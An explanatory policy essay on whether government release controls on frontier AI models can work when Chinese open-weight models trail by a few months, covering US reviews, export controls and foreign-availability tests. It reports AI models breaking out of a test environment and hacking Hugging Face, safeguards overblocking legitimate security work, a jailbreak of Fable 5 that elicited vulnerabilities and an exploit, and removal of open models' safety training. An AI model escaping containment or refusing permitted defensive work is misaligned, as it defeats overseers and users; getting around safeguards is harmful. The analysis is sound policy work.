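# Whether Release Controls on Frontier AI Models Can Work When Chinese Developers Are a Few Months Behind

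## The argument and the terms it uses

A release control is a government measure that delays, conditions or forbids user access to an AI model. In June 2026 the United States applied such controls to its own leading developers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's models Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off worldwide. On June 26 the department let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the order on both models. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners at first. On July 27 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model nearly as good as the best American ones, for anyone to download.

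Critics of release controls think this sequence illustrates a general weakness. A government can hold back its own companies' models, but a few months later foreign developers release models with the abilities that worried it. Defenders answer that a delay of a few months can be worth having. The dispute depends on a handful of terms, several of which people use loosely.

### Hosted access and open weights

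A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model loses this status when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Legislators need a more stable definition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

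Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts until the system can produce humanlike text, and whose final settings hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to use it through someone who has both.

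Under hosted access, the developer keeps the file on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can apply safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from helping with harm. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes several layers of them. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks. Separate programs called classifiers check the output as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, a suspected violation can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and if the answer breaks the rules, the user never sees it. A flag can also trigger a review of many conversations on the account, which helps to tell a persistent attacker from a security engineer who asks similar questions for good reasons.

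Users can get past these layers with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or staging a request so that the safeguards fail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently prevent all of them. But a host that discovers a jailbreak can repair the safeguard for every user at once, close the offending account or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model. Within about a day of Anthropic receiving the June order, nobody outside the company could use either model.

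An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file containing its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The file fits on a consumer hard drive, but running the model takes much more equipment, which users must own or rent. When they run it themselves, Moonshot can't screen the output with a classifier, suspend their accounts or inspect logs. The downloaded model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but users can try to train those refusals away. Hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to do this to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, within weeks of its release on June 13, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

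Nobody can recall published weights. The developer can take down its own page, but copies on other people's disks keep working without any contact with the developer. If a later test finds a dangerous ability or a faulty safeguard, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as the reason open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, while calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

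The lack of a gatekeeper can also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that Hugging Face first tried to use an American hosted model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, for the analysis.

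"Open" and "Chinese" are separate properties, though in 2026 they often go together. American companies publish weights too, and a Chinese company can keep its best model on its own servers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Review, lag and substitutes

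Pre-release review is a release control in which a government tests a model before users get it. The June order against Anthropic was a different kind of release control, since Fable 5 already had customers and the legal instrument was an export licence. The request to OpenAI came before launch, a first for an American developer, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). China has required review by law for some time. Every public-facing AI service there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before deployment, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). That assessment includes strict controls on political content, so it differs from the test American officials have in mind.

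The lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a following model reaching it. A lag figure is hard to interpret without knowing which models, dates and test it is based on. Late in 2026, published figures ranged from 93 days for the best open-weight model on December 3 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) to "up to nine months" for Chinese models (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). A lag figure also depends on whether it compares models available to users (the public lag) or the best models that developers hold internally (the development lag). A government that delays a release narrows the public lag but may not change the development lag, because the developer keeps training its next model during the delay.

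A substitute is another model, available to someone who could not get the first, that is good enough for the same purpose even if it is not equal to the first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to a small group of organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The R Street Institute reports that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same code by running older open-weight models in parallel. The older models were substitutes for that task, but not necessarily for Mythos in general. Searching code in which someone has already found flaws is probably easier than searching code about which nobody knows anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected people to confuse reproducing an individual finding of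 Mythos with matching what Mythos alone can do.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Critics seldom write the whole argument out. Assembled from what several of them have published, it has five premises and two conclusions.

Premise 1: A national review binds only the developers within that government's reach.

Premise 2: Other developers reach the same capability a few months later.

Premise 3: Some of those developers release it, often as open weights.

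Premise 4: The harm depends on who can use the capability, and not on whose model supplies it.

Modest conclusion: Review can delay the general availability of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it.

Premise 5: So short a delay is not worth what it costs.

Strong conclusion: Governments should drop review.

Premise 1 depends on the law and on who complies, so the evidence for it is the text of each rule and its enforcement record. The premise fits the American arrangement of August 2026 well, since companies submit models voluntarily. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that this arrangement "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba). But a government could require developers to have their models tested before selling them in its market, which would give it some leverage over foreign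 developers.

Assessing premise 2 requires dated results from leading and following models on the same tests, preferably tests of the dangerous skill itself, because two models with equal scores in general knowledge or front-end coding may still differ widely at writing working exploits. Premise 3 depends on what Chinese companies do with their best models, and on what Beijing lets them do. The R Street Institute, which sides with the critics, observed that Beijing appeared to be considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it imposed them, the capability would not spread as the argument requires, even if Chinese developers were just as close behind.

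Premise 4 is plausible for deliberate misuse. If a criminal encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital is no better off if the criminal used a Chinese model instead of an American one. Testing the premise would require evidence on whether attackers refused by one model do switch to another, and whether they then get as far. The premise is much weaker for accidents in which a model acts against its operator's wishes, because a review that catches the fault in one American model prevents that model's accidents regardless of what Moonshot publishes.

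If premises 1 to 4 hold, the modest conclusion follows but the strong one does not, because none of the premises concerns the value of delay. A software company that keeps a flaw secret until its patch is ready also achieves only delay, and few people think it should stop doing so.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on premise 5. Suppose a developer would release a model on day 0, a review holds it for *d* days, and a substitute becomes available to everyone on day *L*. The capability then reaches the public on day *d* or day *L*, whichever comes first, so the review delays it by min(*d*, *L*) days. The modest conclusion amounts to the claim that this delay can never exceed *L* days. The strong conclusion requires showing that, for every *d* a government might reasonably choose, the benefit of the delay is smaller than the harm of holding the model for *d* days. If the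 lag is 93 days, a 30-day review delays the capability by the full 30 days, and the substitute makes no difference. A year-long hold delays the capability by only 93 days, but the harm of holding the model lasts for all 365. A short lag is therefore a good argument against long holds but a rather poor one against brief reviews.

The sum is simplified because it treats *L* as fixed, when a hold might change it. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, but they can't do this if nobody outside the developer can query the stronger model. On the other hand, a hold that drives customers to Chinese developers may help those developers catch up.

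The evidence for premise 5 concerns what defenders accomplish in the time they gain and what the delay costs. Dean Ball, who formerly served in the Trump White House, pointed out in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of the expense of training in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves them less time to do so. The benefit of delay probably differs from one danger to another. Software teams can patch a good deal in three months if they get the model first, an arrangement known as a defender-first window. Amodei expects defences against engineered viruses to take years, in which case three months would change little, although each month without such a weapon might be worth more.

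### Who has argued what

Few defenders of review in 2026 denied the modest conclusion. They disagreed with the critics about premise 5 or wanted to make premise 1 false by bringing Chinese developers under the same tests.

The investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, came closest to the strong conclusion. He said an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). In June, Sacks had put the American lead at six to nine months, several times the length of a 30-day review, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The R Street Institute argued that restricting one provider controls access to that provider's model while the capability still spreads, and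 it preferred voluntary federal guidelines. The commentator Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, predicted that Chinese developers will start to close the gap immediately if every American release becomes slow and staggered. OpenAI complied with the government's request in June but did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

Others accepted only the modest conclusion. Graylin and Rosenwasser held that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States should still regulate it at home, as China does. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) grants that restrictions will not fully prevent proliferation, and urges international cooperation instead of abrupt national orders. Mowshowitz condemned the White House's case-by-case decisions as opaque, but thought that the first few weeks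 of a review would do little harm and that a nine-month lead, cut by two months of review, "still seems like enough". Kahn replied to Sacks that China already has some AI rules stricter than the American ones, and that other industries have stayed competitive under safety regulation.

Anthropic, the company that the June order hit hardest, wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Amodei added that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Just Security published a proposal under which the United States, without waiting for Beijing's agreement, would test every sufficiently capable model, including Chinese open-weight ones, and admit to its market only those that pass.

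## How the United States reviewed and restricted model releases in 2026

By 2026 Congress had not given the federal government a general power to test AI models before release or to block their release. Officials instead used voluntary testing agreements, an executive order, an export-control letter to Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI. The letter was the only one of these that was legally binding, and it was in effect for 18 days.

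### Voluntary testing at CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US government. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

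Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses a request, evaluators learn something about its safeguards but little about its underlying ability, which an attacker could use after a successful jailbreak. CAISI can also test models after release and work in classified settings, where officials from other agencies may take part.

The agreements bind only the companies that sign them. NIST mentions no fixed testing period and no power to stop a release, and it describes the improvements developers make after a test as voluntary. So if CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but any order to hold the model has to come from another body.

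### The executive order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find serious flaws in software and write code to exploit them. President Trump responded on June 2 by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

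The benchmark measures advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that passes a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. Since the benchmarking process is classified, outsiders can't check where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it evenly.

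Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, agencies should help operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain such tools.

The order's 30 days of government access come before the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, though summaries often describe them as a period before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, for instance, describes 30 days of access "before deployment". Public release comes after the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the full hold could exceed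 30 days. It could also be much shorter in practice, because a developer that gives the government access while its own staff are still testing the model loses little or no time.

An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. Morrison Foerster report that Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it would make American AI companies less competitive. Axios describes weeks of infighting over how strict and how mandatory the programme should be. The signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The change in review length still matters for the argument about China, because a 90-day review would use up almost all of Raschka's 93-day lag, while a 30-day review uses about a third of it.

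Developers may decline to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. But the clause applies only to that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

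### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general customers, and its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests, including a good number of harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

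Fable 5 had already been through something close to a pre-release review. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's model tester) and several private organisations helped attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once.

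The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

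#### Legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company in confidence that a particular kind of export requires a licence, without first publishing a general rule. The letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown described. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could not simply refuse to comply, because violations of export law carry criminal penalties.

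Lawyers doubted that either provision reached this far. The central problem, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that a customer of Fable 5 receives only answers, while the weights and code stay with Anthropic. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but in 2016 the bureau wrote that potential access alone is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau had also said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, and the bill would have little point if the bureau already had that power.

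Commerce would most likely reply that access makes distillation possible and so amounts to a slow transfer of the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, cited in the essay, raised another theory: individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for making other controlled items. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

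The order's breadth was another difficulty, because the military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries and the order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have it struck down. Whether hosted access counts as an export also matters to developers other than Anthropic. If it does, the Commerce Department can withdraw any American hosted model by letter, without a new law or a public standard. If it doesn't, export law covers only transfers of things like weights and source code, and most frontier models could stay on sale.

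#### The reason for the order

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic gathered that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. As Anthropic understood it on June 12, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws.

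Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The order could not delay access to the capabilities Amazon had demonstrated, because substitutes were already on the market, one of them Chinese. Export law has a test for whether equivalents are available abroad, but nothing public suggests that officials applied it here.

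Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. The bypass was also a better reason for alarm than the bugs in the Amazon report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only safeguards keep ordinary customers from using Mythos's abilities, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A bypass found within days of launch suggests that there are others. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

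#### How the suspension ended

Anthropic worked with the government for about two weeks and trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did judge the original safeguards to be that strong, the suspension probably added little safety.

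On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that a licence was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a public post in which Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the order of June 2 had disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

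Alongside the return, Anthropic committed to giving designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also committed to reporting significant jailbreaks quickly and setting aside computing power for government testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A jailbreak that yields only what weaker models already provide would get a low score for capability gain. Had officials used such a scale in June, the Amazon report would probably not have led to a worldwide shutdown.

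#### What the critics objected to

Most of the criticism was about how the government intervened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had begun to rely on the model. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. Some critics were also suspicious of the government's motive, because the Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a supply-chain risk.

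The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It warns that a president who decides in secret which models may launch could favour a friendly company, or give one political party early access before an election. It calls on Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This proposal and Anthropic's call for a law are both arguments for better release controls. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) instead raised the objection about China, warning on June 30 that the restrictions threatened to slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

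### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had announced in early June that it would comply with the new order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The framework did not yet exist when GPT-5.6 was ready. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

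OpenAI's own results broadly support the comparison. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with the April preview of Mythos on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. In trials on the browser engines Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working attack on its own. OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level on its scale of cyber risk.

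OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies a preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. By then the restriction had lasted 12 days, much less than any published estimate of China's lag.

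The request had no legal force, and officials stated no penalty for refusing. However, the Center for American Progress reads the order against Anthropic, two weeks earlier, as an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, though OpenAI had promised to cooperate before the order, and Axios' source said the company had also begun working with officials on this release before the shutdown. The order could still have put pressure on OpenAI, even if it already intended to cooperate.

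### The August framework and its use

The 60-day deadline for writing the framework fell at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that a White House official said the work was finished on time. Fortune (2026) reports that White House staff went through the text with invited companies on August 4 and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, so American allies and the rest of the industry had to guess what it contained.

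Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly explain either phrase. The definition seems broader than the order's, which mentioned only cyber capabilities, but also narrower, because it excludes open models. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Open models, whose weights nobody can recall, are therefore exempt from the only pre-release review. An American company could in principle avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but few would give away their most valuable product to save 30 days.

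During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they intend to release. Testing a nearly finished model gives more reliable results, but the review is then harder to run alongside the developer's own work, so it delays the release by more of the 30 days.

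Several groups complained about the secrecy. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reported that Senate Democrats called the administration's AI governance unpredictable on the day of the meeting. By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were large ones, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unreleased. On October 13 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

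This makes the framework very hard to evaluate. A model that appears on schedule in the autumn of 2026 may have passed a 30-day review without trouble, been changed because of one, or never entered the process. A late model may have been delayed for reasons unrelated to review. Without a list of the models reviewed, the dates and the outcomes, outsiders cannot work out how much delay the framework causes or how many faults it catches, and the fifth premise of the critics' argument depends on both. The two holds in June, of 18 and 12 days, are better documented, but both came before the framework and are weak evidence of how long a routine review takes.

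### Chinese releases and internal use

None of the measures described so far applied to Moonshot when it published Kimi K3 on July 27. CAISI's testing agreements are with American companies. The August framework is voluntary and excludes open models, so it would not have covered K3 even if Moonshot had volunteered. The letter to Anthropic restricted what an American company could supply to foreigners, whereas an American who downloads K3 is importing a foreign product. CAISI can test K3, but only after its release. Controlling Chinese models would require other powers, such as those over imports or access to the American market.

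The instruments also barely cover how a developer uses a model inside the company. A plan to release triggers the review, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research is not reviewed. The June letter was a partial exception, because it kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 until the controls ended on June 30. Another is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 30 and which provides for stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* places it within a self-regulatory approach, and "morally binding" means that no court will enforce it.

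The August framework's limits on staff access may matter more for the race with China. If most employees lose access to a new model for 30 days, some work on its successor has to wait or be done with an older model, so the developer loses research time as well as sales during the review.

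## What counts as an effective release control

A government may impose a release control to keep a capability from ever becoming available, to delay it, to give defenders time, to learn what new models can do, or to improve the safeguards of the products most people use. A rival that matches the capability a few months later would defeat some of these goals but barely affect others.

### Five aims

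Prevention is the easiest goal for critics to attack, and a rival that publishes its weights defeats it outright. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (U.S. Code, 2021), Congress similarly described one country's export controls on items widely available abroad as "generally" less effective, and called for limiting them to specific national interests. Prevention would require rules that reach every developer near the frontier.

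Holding back a model delays access to its capabilities only until a rival releases a comparable one, so a hold achieves the full delay officials intended only if it is no longer than the rival's lag. A hold twice as long as the lag achieves half the intended delay.

Giving defenders time depends on the same dates, but it also requires defenders to have the model while attackers don't. The June suspension at first failed to do this because Anthropic had to cut off everyone, including defenders. The think tank CEPA complained that an order intended to stop cyberattacks had hurt cyber defenders. A rival's arrival cuts that time short, but the flaws defenders have already patched stay patched.

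Release controls can still inform the government when Chinese developers are close behind. If testers learn in March that an American model can write working exploits, they also learn roughly what Chinese models will be able to do a few months later. A short lag makes that warning more urgent. Officials can get this information without holding back the model, but they need a plan for bad results. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted, standard process for evaluating frontier models and proportionate remedies when problems appear.

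Better safeguards also keep working after a rival model is released, as long as people keep using the products that have them. The classifier Anthropic added in June works for its customers regardless of what Moonshot publishes. But customers can switch to other models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, so its customers probably switch more readily than people who use a chatbot through its own app.

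Attackers have the most reason to switch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Better safeguards on American products are therefore likely to do more against accidents and casual misuse than against determined criminals.

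### Foreign availability

American exporters can challenge a control by showing that foreigners can get the same thing elsewhere. The procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, a part of the export regulations that applies to items under national security controls. An item has foreign availability if it meets four criteria:

- It is available in fact, meaning that the destination country produces it or can obtain it from a third country.
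- It comes from a non-US source, meaning someone outside American jurisdiction.
- Its quality is comparable to that of the controlled item in function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.
- The quantity is sufficient to make the control ineffective. For China and other "controlled countries", this means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly.

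A company can file a claim with evidence such as sales receipts, manuals or a sample of the foreign product. The bureau investigates with help from other agencies, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within four months of the start of the assessment. If the secretary finds foreign availability, the national security control normally has to end. The President can keep it in place for six months, but the government must use that time to negotiate with the source country to end the availability. The President can extend the control for up to 12 more months if the negotiations are progressing. If they fail, the bureau removes the licence requirement.

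The Bureau of Industry and Security lists only one assessment on its page about the programme. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI claimed that China already had its own supply of a type of plasma etching equipment used to make semiconductors. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer of the equipment and a factory that used it. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), the department agreed that the Chinese tools were comparable and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective. In May 2015 a further rule in the Federal Register (2015) made the equipment eligible for a licence exception. The exception came ten months after SEMI's claim, which is longer than the highest recent estimate of China's lag in AI.

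To see how the test would apply to an AI model, suppose the June order against Fable 5 had stayed in force and a company had challenged it in the autumn by citing Kimi K3, which was then a few months old.

K3 would easily count as available in fact, because China produces it and people in other countries can download it. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that Chinese officials have held since June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such restrictions could affect K3's successors, but they could not undo K3's release. They would also not affect availability in China, because an item counts as available to the country that produces it.

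The source is foreign too, because Moonshot is in Beijing. A claimant should disclose how far the foreign item is based on American technology, so officials might ask whether Moonshot had trained K3 on an American model's outputs. But the definition of a foreign source depends on the supplier's location, so a model distilled from an American one would probably still qualify.

Quantity is less straightforward to assess for software than for etching machines. Copying a model file costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes a lot of hardware. The bureau would have to estimate how many copies of K3 the Chinese military could run on its chips, and whether access to Fable 5 would add much.

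The case would probably depend on whether K3 is of comparable quality to Fable 5. AKE's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators placed K3 third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is close, but a composite score doesn't establish that K3 is equally good at writing exploits, the ability that worried officials. The bureau also had no list entry for model weights that set a performance threshold. Harvard Law Review notes that the rule that would have created such an entry was rescinded in May 2025. Without a threshold, the government could argue that K3 must equal Fable 5, while the claimant could argue that K3 only needs to be good enough to do the damage officials feared.

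If the claimant won, a presidential override would achieve little. American diplomats might persuade Beijing to keep the next model in China, but no agreement could make a file unavailable once people all over the world have copied it.

The procedure might not have applied to the June order, since that order rested partly on a provision about military-intelligence users. In 2018, Congress substantially repealed the 1979 act behind Part 768, as the U.S. Code records, but the replacement law requires a similar assessment process. It also makes officials consider foreign development when they identify emerging technologies to control.

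The rescinded rule had a more automatic version of the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. But according to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs and Certain Closed AI* (2025), the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. If officials had measured power by composite benchmarks, the publication of K3 would have exempted Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which K3 outranked, but not Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each better open-weight release would have widened the exemption without anyone having to file a claim.

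Foreign availability is a reasonable test of whether a control still denies something to a foreign buyer. It depends on what the buyer can get now, so a control such as a brief review could pass even if a rival model will probably appear in three months. The test is less useful for the other aims, because a control can fail it and still give the government useful information or customers a better safeguard.

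### Marginal risk

The other established test is how much harm a release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from intentional misuse of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus would pose little marginal risk by doing so, even if its answer looks alarming on its own.

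Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, establishes how much of that harm already occurs, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that the model makes things worse, assesses how easily defenders could respond to the change, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies had not demonstrated an increase in risk, though the dangers they described may still be real.

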